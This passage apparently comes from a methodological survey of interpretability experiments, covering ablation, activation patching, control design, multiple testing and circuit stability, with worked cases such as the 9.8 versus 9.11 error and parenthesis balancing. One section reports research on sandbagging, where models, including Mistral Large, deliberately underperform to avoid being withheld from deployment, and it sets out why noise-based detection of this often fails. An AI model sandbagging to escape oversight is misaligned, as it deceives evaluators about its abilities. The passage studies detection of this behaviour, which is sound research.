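The published results do not include this comparison. It also cannot be derived from the error counts of Bie and colleagues, because their column sums include the incoming carry. Both 147 + 255 and 240 + 160 count as close carries with a sum of 10, but lookahead predicts errors only on the first. In random problems, about half of all close carries have digits that add up to 9 before the incoming carry is added.

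The five datasets come closer, but each averages over many values of *u*. With a spread of 0.05 and otherwise random digits, noise would produce average error rates of about 32% when a carry from the units passes through the tens and 24% when the tens digits add up to 9 without a carry. On the other three datasets, it would produce errors in no more than about 3% of sums. These predictions are nearer to the measured rates than the lookahead rule's 50%, but with only 100 sums per dataset, a rate of 3% is hard to distinguish from zero.

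A few dozen sums of each kind would be enough to distinguish a 2% error rate from a 50% one, and the test needs no access to the network's activations. Round numbers may be easy for other reasons, perhaps because they are common in training text, so the test should include nearby sums such as 241 + 160. For that sum, the noise explanation still predicts a 42% error rate and the lookahead explanation predicts no errors. A model that makes no mistakes on three-digit sums would need to be tested on longer ones.

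### Predictions for two interventions

An ablation or noise test could then check whether the network computes the carry the way its errors suggest. The figures below are error rates predicted from the two accounts, not experimental results. They are rates over many problems of each kind, and they assume that the researcher can alter the relevant quantity without disturbing anything else.

To remove the units information, suppose the researcher mean-ablates whatever carries *u* to the position where the model writes the hundreds digit. With random digits, the average of *u* is 9. Under the noise account, the estimate becomes

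t/10 + 0.09 + e

For 340 + 250, the ablation raises it from 0.90 + e to 0.99 + e and raises the chance of a false carry from 2% to 42%. Under the lookahead account, the ablation has no effect, because the rule never uses the units digits.

Suppose the researcher injects noise with a spread of 0.05 into the carry estimate, matching the assumed internal noise. Under the noise account, the total spread becomes √2 × 0.05, or about 0.071. The lookahead rule has no continuous potential, so the closest equivalent is to add the same noise to the tens digits' contribution to it, which gives a spread of 0.5 in *t*. If the network rounds the result to the nearest whole number, it will read a 10 as a 9 about 16% of the time and then guess.

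| *t*, *u* | Noise account: units removed | Noise account: noise added | Lookahead: units removed | Lookahead: noise added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 0 | 2% → 42% | 2% → 8% | 50% → 50% | 50% → 50% |
| 9, 12 | 34% → 58% | 34% → 39% | 50% → 50% | 50% → 50% |
| 10, 0 | 50% → 4% | 50% → 50% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 8% |
| 8, 18 | 34% → 1% | 34% → 39% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 8% |

Removing the units distinguishes the accounts most clearly. Under the noise account, it should make the model much less accurate on sums like 340 + 250 and almost eliminate its errors on sums like 240 + 160. Those errors would disappear because the average units sum of 9 moves the estimate away from the threshold, not because the units information was faulty. Over all random problems, the error rate would rise from 3.9% to 5.4%. A researcher who tested the ablation only on the model's errors would miss much of this damage.

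The replacement value matters here as well. Zero ablation would make the network treat every units column as summing to 0. Under the noise account, every problem with t = 10 would then have a potential of exactly 1 and an error rate of 50%, and the network would miss nearly every carry that passes through a 9.

Adding noise is a less decisive test because both accounts predict more errors, although they differ on which sums are affected. The noise account predicts that the added errors depend on the units digits, while the lookahead account predicts that sums with the same *t* behave alike whatever their units digits. If later layers suppress the noise, neither account's predicted figures will hold.

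### Finding the carry inside a model

Both interventions require the researcher to know where the network keeps the units information or the carry estimate. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, had difficulty locating them in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, which wrote out its reasoning as it added. Probes could decode the carries, but pushing activations along the probes' directions did not change the answers in the predicted way.

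Dalton then used 64 pairs of problems with opposite carries into a chosen column. Swapping the carry should have changed only that column's digit. A learned swap produced the predicted answer in 12.5% of cases in the finished model and 1.6% at an earlier stage of training. Activation patching at layer 27, over the eight tokens before the column's calculation, never produced it. The network may spread the carry over many components or represent it nonlinearly. Dalton notes that the interventions may also have been in the wrong place. The model had written out its working, so it may have been able to recover the carry from other positions in the text.

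Ablating the wrong location could make one account look like the other. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identifies groups of MLP neurons that produce particular digits of a sum. The paper replaces the activity of the units-digit neurons with activity from a sum that carries, to test whether the tens digit also rises by one. The results suggest that separate mechanisms handle the carry. If so, ablating the units-digit neurons could leave the hundreds digit unchanged even in a model that uses the units column to estimate the carry. This result would match the lookahead prediction, but only because the ablation missed the information it was meant to remove.

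A clean test is possible in small networks trained only on arithmetic. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024), swapping just the carry that decides a digit changed only that digit, while matched control swaps did not change it. Several redundant components passed the carry along, so ablating them one at a time would not have revealed any of them.

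## When a perturbation removes an error

In the addition example, removing the units digits could correct errors even though nothing was wrong with those digits. Many experiments on errors end with a correction like this. The researcher changes something inside the network, the wrong answer becomes right, and the changed part looks like the culprit. The argument runs:

1. The model answers a question incorrectly.
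2. With component C altered, and the question and weights unchanged, the model answers correctly.
3. Therefore C caused the error.

The first two statements show only that the answer depended on C's activity. The third requires further assumptions, each of which could be false.

Few other changes of the same size should have corrected the answer. Near-ties fail this test, because almost any disturbance can reverse them.

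The perturbation should also not remove the error just by making the same answer more likely on every input. A perturbation that makes a model more likely to write "are" will correct "The keys to the cabinet is", but it will also push the model towards the error "The key to the cabinets are".

The change also should not supply the right answer. If a researcher copies the entire final-layer activation at the answer position from a run that ended in "are", the model will write "are", and the researcher learns nothing about the mistake. In subtler cases, the change supplies information the model lacked rather than the answer itself. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studied how four small models from 2024 check worked solutions containing mistakes such as "5 + 8 = 16". The models judged a solution mainly in their middle layers, using attention heads that compare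 the numbers written in it, but they computed the sum itself mostly in higher layers, too late for the check. Adding activations from the higher layers to the lower ones made the models much better at spotting errors, because it gave the lower layers a result they had lacked.

Finally, C may only pass on an error that began elsewhere. Suppose an early head wrongly marks "keys" as singular and a later head copies that mark to "cabinet". Patching the later head corrects the verb, even though that head copied accurately. To check for this, a researcher can correct the later head's input without changing the head itself. If its output is then right, the error began earlier in the network.

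### Repairs that favour one answer

Suppose a model outputs "first" or "second" to indicate which of two numbers is larger, and an intervention adds 1 to the logit of "first" on every question. Without the intervention, when "first" is right, the model gets 20 questions in 100 wrong, each by 0.5 logits. When "second" is right, it gets 5 in 100 wrong and another 20 right by only 0.5 logits. All other margins are at least 1 logit.

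| Right answer | Questions | Errors before | Errors corrected | New errors | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 100 | 5 | 0 | 20 | 25 |
| Both | 200 | 25 | 20 | 20 | 25 |

A researcher who tried the intervention only on the 25 errors would report that it corrected 80% of them, even though accuracy over all the questions stays at 87.5%. An ablation can have the same effect as the added constant if the removed component contributes about the same amount to one answer on every question.

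New errors don't prove that a repair is spurious, though, because correcting a real bias usually creates some. Suppose the logit of "first" minus the logit of "second" is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is +1 when "first" is right and −2 when "second" is right. The model is then biased towards "second" by 0.5. With 1,000 questions of each kind, it makes 159 errors when "first" is right and 23 when "second" is right. Adding 0.5 to the logit of "first" changes both counts to 67. This corrects 92 errors and creates 44, so the total falls from 182 to 134.

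Researchers therefore need to count corrections and new errors separately for each right answer, which requires also running the intervention on questions the model already gets right.

### 9.8 and 9.11

In 2024, some language models wrongly ranked 9.11 above 9.8. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) studied this error in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where it depended on the prompt's format. The model always output 9.11 when the question followed "Q:" and the prompt ended with "A:", but always output 9.8 when the prompt was the plain question followed by "Answer:".

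Sandoval copied activations from the successful layout into the failing one. Replacing a whole layer's activations turned the output into fragments of code. Replacing only the output of the attention heads in layer 10 corrected the answer in all 1,000 trials, while the same patch at other layers did not. Copying in the opposite direction produced the error in all 1,000 trials. Sandoval then patched subsets of layer 10's 32 heads and reports that any eight even-numbered heads were enough to correct the answer, seven never were, and no combination of odd-numbered heads worked.

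All 1,000 trials used the same prompt, at temperature zero (greedy decoding) and with fixed random seeds. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 99.7% to 100% for the success rate, which would make sense if the outcome could vary between trials, as it could if each used a new question. Here the other 999 trials repeat the first, apart from any rounding differences, so they show only that the software is reproducible, and the result amounts to one success on one question. Determinism also makes it hard to explain why the paper gives an error rate of 95%, rather than 0% or 100%, for a third layout.

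Sandoval also tested other pairs of numbers.

| Numbers | Plain layout | "Q:" and "A:" layout | Success of the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Right | Wrong | 100% |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Right | Right | Not applicable |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Right | Right | Not applicable |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Right | Right | Not applicable |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Unclear | Wrong | 0% |

According to the text, the intervention works whenever the error appears, and this is put at 80% of the pairs. In the table, the error appears in two pairs and the intervention corrects one. If the two were a random sample of such pairs, the 95% interval for the success rate would run from 1% to 99%.

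The patch failed on 10.9 and 10.11, the only pair for which the plain layout gave no clear answer. The patch therefore had no clearly correct run to copy from, so we would expect it to fail here if it works by importing the right choice. Sandoval suggests a different explanation, that the model splits these numbers into tokens differently.

A bias towards the first number would explain the success equally well, because 9.8 comes first in the question. Applying the patch to the three pairs the model already got right could have tested this, especially 7.85 and 7.9, where the larger number comes second, but the table doesn't include those results. A better test would be to copy layer 10's activity from the plain question about 7.85 and 7.9 into the failing question about 9.8 and 9.11. The model should then answer 9.8 if the patch repairs how it handles the layout, or 9.11 if the patch transfers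 the choice "the second number".

Sandoval finds that patching seven heads fails and patching eight succeeds, and interprets this as evidence that the network switches between discrete modes. With a single deterministic prompt, however, the success rate can only be 0% or 100%, so even a gradual change will look like a jump. Suppose the margin starts at −1.5 and each patched head adds 0.2. The margin is then −0.1 with seven heads and +0.1 with eight. Plotting the margin instead of the success rate would show whether the change is abrupt or gradual.

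The division between even and odd heads is more surprising, because a head's number has no special meaning in the design. If 16 of the 32 heads were useful and their numbers were arbitrary, the chance that they would be exactly the even ones would be about 1 in 600 million. A mistake in how the code selects heads could produce the same pattern, so the finding needs an independent check. Sandoval also reports testing every subset of the even heads and every subset of the odd ones 50 times each. That would take about 6.5 million runs, which is hard to reconcile with the reported four to five hours of computing. The results for single heads also conflict, since one table gives a success rate of 0% and a figure gives 100% for each even head. An appendix even gives the "Q:" and "A:" prompt as the layout that always succeeds.

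Transluce, a research organisation, had examined the same mistake in October 2024 with Monitor, its tool for inspecting and changing the activity of neurons. According to Sandoval, Monitor identified neurons associated with the September 11 attacks and with Bible verses, and turning these down reduced the error rate by 21%. This explanation is more specific than a faulty layer because it includes what the unwanted activity represents, but turning the neurons down left most of the errors in place. Answer bias may again explain the improvement, because turning down neurons that respond to "9.11" might make the model less likely to choose 9.11. Testing pairs in which 9.11 is the larger number, such as 9.11 and 9.08, would reveal this bias. If the neurons instead cause errors by bringing in irrelevant meanings, turning them down should not make the model less accurate on those pairs.

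Sandoval then tested eight neurons that were more active in the failing layout. Moving their activity towards its values in the successful layout never corrected the answer, and most of them had nearly the same activity in both layouts. This was not a replication of Transluce's result, because Sandoval selected the neurons by comparing two layouts. Sandoval describes a control with eight random neurons but doesn't give its outcome.

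### Strengthening the components that work

*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025), a study of unbalanced parentheses, handles answer bias better. It tested seven models from 2024 or earlier on unfinished lines of code such as "print(str(str(123", which need between one and four closing parentheses. Each model has a separate token for each of the four possible endings. All seven got one and two parentheses right, but most did badly on three or four. Every GPT-2 model scored 0% on four.

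Rai and colleagues scored each head and neuron separately by multiplying its output by the model's final matrix and checking which of the four endings ranked highest. A head that always promotes the same ending would score 100% on one type of line and 0% on the others, so they counted a component as sound only if it reached 70% on at least two types. In CodeLlama-7b, 27 of the 1,024 heads reached 70% on exactly one type, six on two types, and only one on all four. That head was almost always right, while the whole model averaged 96%.

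Most components raised the scores of wrong endings along with the right one. For example, one CodeLlama neuron can raise the score of a single parenthesis when its activation is negative and the scores of longer endings when it is positive, but it cannot favour four parentheses without also favouring three. Rai and colleagues concluded that the models make errors because many unreliable components outweigh a few reliable ones.

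To test this, they ranked the heads by reliability and multiplied the outputs of the best ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening ten heads raised accuracy on three and four parentheses from 0% to about 100%. Strengthening up to 60 heads raised every model's accuracy to about 100% on every type of line, except GPT-2 Small's on four parentheses.

This is good evidence against a simple answer bias. The researchers strengthened the same heads on all four types of line, each with a different right answer. A constant push towards four parentheses would have caused errors on the lines that needed one or two, but accuracy on those stayed almost perfect.

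The gain is less impressive than it looks because the 150 test lines of each type were nearly repeats of one question. They came from the same template as the training lines and differed only in a three-digit number, which does not affect how many parentheses a line needs. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data may have exaggerated the method's effectiveness. Its gains were smaller on arithmetic, where each problem has its own answer. Pythia-6.9b improved from 14.4% to 34.7% on multiplication and from 25.4% to 31.7% on addition. Llama-3-8B improved from 82.3% to 84.3% on addition, and GPT-2 XL stayed at 0%.

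They also checked for harm on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, after strengthening 20 heads chosen for parentheses.

| Model | Solved before | Solved after | Net change in problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 30.48% | 29.87% | −1 |
| Llama-2-7b | 11.58% | 17.07% | +9 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 10.36% | 10.97% | +1 |

These totals are net changes, so a loss of one problem could mean that CodeLlama lost one and gained none, or lost eleven and gained ten. With more heads, up to 60, CodeLlama and Pythia lost between 1 and 1.5 percentage points.

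The experiment strengthened the reliable components and left the others unchanged, so it doesn't establish that the unreliable components caused the errors. Suppose the reliable heads contribute +2.0 to the margin and everything else contributes −2.5, for a total of −0.5. Multiplying the reliable contribution by 1.5 raises the margin to +0.5. The unreliable components may have been too strong, as Rai and colleagues believe, but the reliable heads may have been too weak because they received poor information about the number of open parentheses. Comparing lines of the same type that the model gets right and wrong would help distinguish these explanations. If the unreliable components are the cause, the reliable heads should contribute about +2.0 in both cases, and the negative contribution from the other components should be larger when the model errs.

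GPT-2 Small is a problem for their explanation. Its heads were about as reliable as those of GPT-2 Medium, and the two models did about equally badly on four parentheses, but strengthening the best heads repaired only GPT-2 Medium. Rai and colleagues attribute this to a factor they have not identified.

### Repairs that work in many places

Rai and colleagues found two non-overlapping sets of four attention heads in Pythia-6.9b, and strengthening either set raised accuracy on the four-parenthesis task to about 100%. Either result alone would have suggested that fixing the errors depended on those four heads.

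In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model, on questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Earlier researchers had used probes to find the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose activity best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to the output of these heads made the model more truthful. Wang and Veitch confirmed that the same procedure worked much worse at 16 random heads, which seemed to show that the choice of heads mattered.

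They then replaced the fixed vector with an edit trained to produce truthful answers. At the 16 chosen heads, the trained edit worked about as well as fine-tuning across all the attention layers. At 16 random heads, it often worked just as well. They also trained edits at 24 randomly chosen heads, one head at a time. Five of these edits were as effective as the fine-tuning, and none of those five heads had stood out in the probe tests.

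The random heads failed at first because the fixed vector suited them badly, and a better edit removed most of the difference. A trained edit contains information from the truthful answers used to train it, so it can succeed wherever later layers respond to that information. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* reaches a similar conclusion about edits to weights.

A failed repair is weak evidence too. In GPT-2 Medium, strengthening ten reliable heads raised accuracy on four parentheses to about 100%. When Rai and colleagues also strengthened five heads that carry information between earlier positions, accuracy fell to 4%, even though patching had identified those five heads as important for the task. A component can be necessary for a task even if doubling its output makes the network perform badly.

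### When noise raises accuracy

In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) proposed using rises in accuracy under noise to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. They reasoned that random noise should almost never help a model that is already performing as well as it can, but that in a sandbagging model it may disrupt whatever holds performance down while leaving much of the underlying ability intact.

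They added Gaussian noise to the model's weights instead of its activations. For each test they tried 100 noise levels with five random seeds and recorded

improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise

To create sandbagging, they prompted models to answer incorrectly or trained them to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. In the most realistic case, they asked Mistral Large to do its best at arithmetic but also showed it a note stating that developers would not deploy a model that did well. Across all the tests, the ratio ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 for ordinary models and from 1.18 to 10.29 for sandbagging ones.

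Mistral Large provides the strongest evidence. After reading the note, the unmodified model solved 20 of 30 word problems, while two versions with added noise solved all 30. Guessing cannot explain the improvement, because the problems had no answer options. The unmodified model sometimes wrote that it would answer incorrectly to stay below the threshold, but those two noisy versions did not mention the incentive.

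A high ratio is harder to interpret when the starting score is very low. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the model gets a fraction *a* right, and noise flips right and wrong answers equally often, with probability *p*. The new accuracy is

a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p = a + p(1 − 2a)

This is higher than *a* whenever *a* is below one half. With *a* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.2, accuracy rises from 10% to 26%, a ratio of 2.6, even though the noise only scrambled some answers. The highest ratio that Tice and colleagues measured, 10.29, implies a starting score below 10% on questions where guessing among four options would give 25%. A score that low already suggests the model could recognise many of the right answers in order to avoid them. Noise adds evidence of ability only if it raises the score clearly above chance.

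The ratio is also biased upwards because it uses the best of 500 scores. Suppose noise leaves a model's average accuracy at 60% but gives the scores a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best of 500 independent scores will be about 66%, which gives a ratio of 1.10. Choosing a noise vector on one set of questions and measuring the gain on another would remove this bias.

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) found that noise can improve ordinary models. They generated thousands of noisy copies of a model, kept the 50 that did best on training questions, and combined their answers to new questions by voting. For the base version of OLMo-3-7B, this raised accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 31.3% to 59.3%, compared with 36.2% for voting without noise. Gan and Isola argue that nobody had trained OLMo to sandbag, because its training data and methods are public. On some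 tasks, most random changes to the weights raised accuracy.

Some of these gains are only in formatting. Gan and Isola broke down the results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school word problems. On 19.0% of the questions, the original model had the right number but in a form that the grading program rejected, and the noisy copies corrected the form. On another 12.3%, the copies corrected the answer itself, and they introduced errors on only 0.7%. The copies that improved most on one task tended to do worse on others, so a test on a single benchmark would miss much of the decline in performance.

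Noise can also help much simpler networks. *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025) reports that, in networks reduced to the signs of their weights, adding moderate noise before taking the signs improved accuracy. Too little noise had no benefit, and too much brought accuracy close to chance. The paper compares this to stochastic resonance.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) later found much weaker results than Tice and colleagues had. It tested two versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct trained to underperform on certain tasks unless given a password. The ratio averaged 1.094 (standard deviation 0.116) on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 (standard deviation 0.076) where it was not. Models that had only been told to sandbag typically had ratios of about 2. If the ratios are normally distributed, a threshold halfway between the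 two averages would flag about 60% of the sandbagging cases and 36% of the others. The paper concludes that the method is unreliable and cannot distinguish sandbagging from ordinary failure to bring out a model's full ability.

The difference probably depends on how the model underperforms. An instruction in the prompt affects the answer only if the model keeps following it, and a small disturbance may stop the model from doing so. One of the two Llama models had learned in training to imitate a weaker model's answers, so it may have had no separate mechanism for underperforming that noise could disrupt. Even a large, repeatable gain would not show where such a mechanism is, because the noise changes weights throughout the network. Locating it would require adding noise to one component at a time, or ablating one at a time, and any improvement would then be open to the same objections as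 other repairs.

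## Controls, statistics and the assumptions behind a causal claim

Several repairs in the previous section looked convincing only because nobody had tried the same change on other components or questions. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, added such comparisons one at a time to an ordinary ablation experiment on GPT-2 small, and almost every one changed the conclusion.

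### An audit of head ablations

The experiment uses a copying task in which the prompt gives four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model should produce the fourth. Huang zero-ablated each of the model's 144 heads separately and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

The audit started from existing code that ablated the wrong values. Each attention layer in GPT-2 small has 12 heads, and the model multiplies their joined outputs by a matrix before adding the result to the residual stream. The code zeroed a head-sized slice after that multiplication, when each number already combined the outputs of all 12 heads.

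Suppose a layer has two heads with outputs z₁ = 3 and z₂ = 1, and the matrix turns them into z₁ + 2z₂ and 2z₁ − z₂, so the layer's output is (5, 5). Ablating head 1 means setting z₁ to 0, which gives (2, −1). The faulty code would instead set the first output number to 0, which gives (0, 5). This leaves in part of head 1's contribution and removes part of head 2's.

Across the 144 heads, the effects measured with the faulty and the corrected code had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads had none in common. Two unrelated rankings would have no overlap in their top five about 84% of the time. The mistake is hard to notice because the faulty code still changes the output and produces a ranking. A researcher can catch it by checking that the ablation changes only the chosen head's numbers just before the multiplication.

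Accuracy would have hidden much of the corrected ablation's effect. GPT-2 small copies the right word 99.5% of the time, with an average log-probability of −0.83, or a probability of 44%. Removing one of the five strongest heads lowers the log-probability by about 0.41 on average, which reduces the probability to 29%. The right word can easily remain the model's first choice at that level. Huang also used a control task, adding two numbers of up to 20. The model scores 0% on it, so accuracy can't fall however much an ablation disturbs the model.

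Log-probability has its own weakness in research on errors, because it can improve for the right answer even as the model starts making an error. This happens if the right answer goes from 30% to 35% while a wrong answer goes from 20% to 45%. The margin between the two answers would show the error by turning negative.

To avoid the bias that comes from reporting only the best scores, Huang chose the five heads on half of the 200 copying examples and measured them on the other half, where their average effect was 0.412 nats (95% interval 0.353 to 0.474). For comparison, 1,000 random draws of five heads averaged 0.029, and 1,000 draws of five other heads from the same layers averaged 0.051. No draw reached 0.412. The p-value is

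p = (k + 1)/(B + 1)

where *k* of the *B* draws do at least as well as the chosen heads. Here it is 1/1,001, the lowest value that 1,000 draws can give.

That p-value is weaker evidence than it appears. The heads ranked almost identically in the two halves (rank correlation 0.974), and when a ranking is that stable, its top five heads will beat random heads regardless of why they are important. Huang also averaged the effects of ablating heads one at a time and never removed all five together, so the result doesn't account for any self-repair among them.

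The arithmetic task tests whether the heads matter for copying in particular. Removing them lowered the log-probability of the correct sums by about 0.27 nats, so their effect on copying was only 0.139 nats larger. About 8% of random sets of heads had a copying advantage at least that large (p = 0.078). Huang then did one larger run, with 500 examples per task, having committed in advance to report the result. The advantage shrank to 0.056 and p rose to 0.274. More examples make the estimate of each head's effect more precise, but this p-value measures how unusual the chosen heads are among other heads, so a small, real advantage can keep a high p-value however many examples are added. On DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the advantage was 0.492 (p = 0.001).

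Arithmetic was also an awkward comparison because the model can't do it. If only the right answer's logit changes, and by a small amount, its log-probability changes by about 1 − P times as much, where P is the answer's probability. A fall in the logit therefore lowers the log-probability by almost the same amount on the sums, where P is about 0.06%, but by only a little over half that amount on copying. The same disturbance looks larger on the sums, which makes an effect specific to copying harder to detect.

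### What a control should match

A control is fair if removing it would disturb the network about as much as removing the component under test, apart from any effect of the role being tested. The control's layer matters because every later layer processes the disturbance. In Huang's experiment, heads from the same layers as the chosen five had nearly twice the average effect of random heads. Activation size and frequency matter because removing a feature strongly active on half of all tokens changes far more than removing one weakly active on one in a thousand.

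Two components can match in all these respects and still disturb the output by very different amounts when ablated, so the researcher should also compare how much each ablation changes the output on unrelated prompts. Matching controls by their effect on the behaviour under study would defeat the purpose, because they would then be guaranteed to have the same effect as the component being tested.

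*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of control. The researchers pushed the activations of Llama-3.3-70B towards an unrelated topic while it answered 38 practical questions. In 3.8% of 4,877 answers, the model broke off with words such as "wait, that's not right" and then gave a better answer. The researchers suspected that 26 sparse-autoencoder features were involved in this self-correction. They had found these features by comparing answers paired with the matching question to answers paired with a different one. Setting the features to zero reduced the rate of successful self-correction to 2.8%.

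The control was to remove three random sets of 26 features, matched for how often and how strongly they were active. The rate was then 4.2%. All the features came from the same layer. To check for general damage, a second language model gave the first attempt in each answer a score out of 100. The average was 26.3 without the ablation and 27.4 with it, so removing the 26 features hardly affected the quality of the first attempts.

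If the answers were independent, the fall from 3.8% to 2.8% would be 2.8 times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The evidence that these 26 features are special is weaker, because with only three random sets, Huang's formula can't give a p-value below 1/4. Reaching 0.05 would take at least 19 sets.

The matching may also have failed during steering, because McKenzie and colleagues matched the features on ordinary text without steering. The 26 features were 4.4 times as active in the off-topic part of answers that the model went on to correct as in answers without a correction. Removing them may therefore have removed much more activity than removing the random sets did. A stricter control would match activity during steering and use the same kind of search to pick features for another contrast, such as formal and informal answers.

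### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists face a similar problem when they infer what a brain region does from the effects of an injury. In a single dissociation, damage impairs one ability and spares another. But the impaired task may be harder, so that damage anywhere would affect it first. A double dissociation adds a second patient, with damage elsewhere and the opposite pattern. After surgery removed much of his hippocampus, Henry Molaison could still repeat a short list of digits but could not form lasting memories of events. Other patients remember events but can hold only one or two digits in mind, so a difference in difficulty can't explain both patterns.

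Some errors are easier to correct than others. Suppose ablating head C corrects 40% of a model's close-carry errors in addition but only 2% of its misalignment errors. If the margins are about −0.2 for the close-carry errors and −2 for the misalignment errors, random noise of a suitable size would correct 42% and 2%, so the difference alone is not evidence that C handles carries.

Now suppose ablating head D corrects 5% of the close-carry errors and 50% of the misalignments. A general disturbance should correct more of the errors with small margins, so it can't explain this result unless the model is far more sensitive to D on misaligned problems. Together, the two results are good evidence that the two kinds of error depend on different parts of the network, but they don't show what either head computes.

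Even a single dissociation can be hard to find. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, looked for features that detect ungrammatical sentences, using pairs of sentences that differ in one word. They set three requirements. Ablating the features should raise the probability of ungrammatical sentences more than ablating random features does, leave grammatical sentences almost unchanged, and affect ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones. In each of six models, at least six of 13 kinds of violation met the first requirement. Only one kind, in GPT-2, met all three with statistical significance.

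The results for subject–verb agreement show why the second requirement matters. Ablating 15 features in one layer of GPT-2 raised the log-probability of sentences with the wrong verb by 0.26 nats, while ablating random features slightly lowered it. But ablating the same 15 features also raised the log-probability of the correct sentences by 0.23 nats, so the comparison with random features was not enough to show that the 15 features detect agreement errors.

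The third requirement is stricter than described because Hardy and Padó compare the two sentences' log-probabilities after the ablation without subtracting the model's original preference. For agreement between determiner and noun, the ablation raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.19 and of grammatical ones by 0.05, the selective pattern they were looking for. The ablation still failed the test because the model preferred the grammatical sentences by 0.52 afterward. The negative result therefore depends mainly on the second requirement.

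### The best of many components

Testing every head creates many chances for a false discovery. If none of 144 heads has any effect and the researcher tests each at the 5% level, about seven will appear significant on average. The largest effect will typically be about 2.6 standard errors above zero, which would look convincing if the researcher reported only that head.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/144, or about 0.00035. This keeps the chance of even one false discovery below 5%. But 1,000 random draws can't give a p-value below about 0.001, so a control like Huang's would need at least 2,879 draws to reach the corrected threshold. The correction also misses more weak effects as the number of components grows. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists better multiple-testing methods for screening thousands of neurons among the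 contributions statisticians could make to interpretability. A simpler solution is to choose the components first, then test only those on held-out data.

### Correlated prompts and unstable circuits

A large number of prompts can contain little independent evidence. If *n* prompts come from templates with *m* prompts each, and the effects on two prompts from the same template have correlation ρ, the effective sample size for estimating the average effect is

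n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 prompts from ten templates and ρ = 0.2, the effective sample size is 1,000/20.8, or about 48. Running one prompt 1,000 times, as in the experiment on 9.8 and 9.11, gives an effective sample size of 1.

The circuit found can depend heavily on the prompt template. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a circuit separately for each of 1,000 prompts on subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups, so a circuit averaged over all the prompts might describe neither group.

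A random split puts every template in both halves of the data. A result can then replicate almost perfectly on the held-out half but fail on new wording. Huang's correlation of 0.974, for example, comes from one template. Holding out whole templates is a much better test. McKenzie and colleagues similarly repeated their ablation on 20 questions from new subjects, where self-correction fell by 30–45% from a baseline of 5.0%.

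Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change when the data change. They computed exact effects for every connection in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time, and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. With that much variation, 100 independent prompts would still estimate the average with a standard error of about 5% of its value. Explaining a particular error is harder, because a connection's effect on that prompt may be far from its average. Most circuit searches rely on fast approximations, for which the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

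Méloux and colleagues repeated a circuit search on 100 resampled versions of each dataset and compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. The average over three tasks and three models was 0.561. At that value, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. They tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, which would mean about 89 shared connections.

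Much of this instability may come from the cut-off. A connection just above the threshold in one sample can fall just below it in the next, even if its estimated effect has barely changed. Méloux and colleagues accept that there may be a stable core surrounded by changing connections, and that their index would not detect this pattern. The choice of method can matter even more than the sample. On one task in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, changing how the search combined scores and what it used as replacement activity produced a circuit whose overlap with the typical one was only 0.086.

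Paraphrased prompts gave a higher average overlap, 0.799. This average leaves out subject–verb agreement, where the two groups of templates appeared, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the finding about templates.

### Looking at the results more than once

Researchers often check their results as an experiment runs and stop when the evidence looks strong enough. If there is no effect and they test five times at evenly spaced points, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is about 14%.

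Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes confidence intervals that stay valid however often the researcher looks. The researcher first defines the claim as an average score between 0 and 1 over a stated population of inputs and interventions. For a sample size *n* fixed in advance, a standard interval extends this far on either side of the measured average:

√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

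δ is the accepted chance of error, usually 5%. To allow for repeated looks, the method replaces δ with δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²) after *n* prompts. These smaller chances sum to δ over all possible *n*, so the interval has at most a 5% chance of ever missing the true value. This correction widens the interval, which with 2,000 prompts extends 0.070 on either side instead of 0.030.

A second version gives much narrower intervals by betting against each possible value *m* of the average. For each *m*, a hypothetical bettor starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it by 1 + λ(Y − m) after each score *Y*, choosing the stake λ from earlier results only. If *m* is the true average, the bets are fair and the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The researcher can therefore rule out any *m* for which the capital reaches 20. When scores vary little, the researcher can rule out wrong values quickly.

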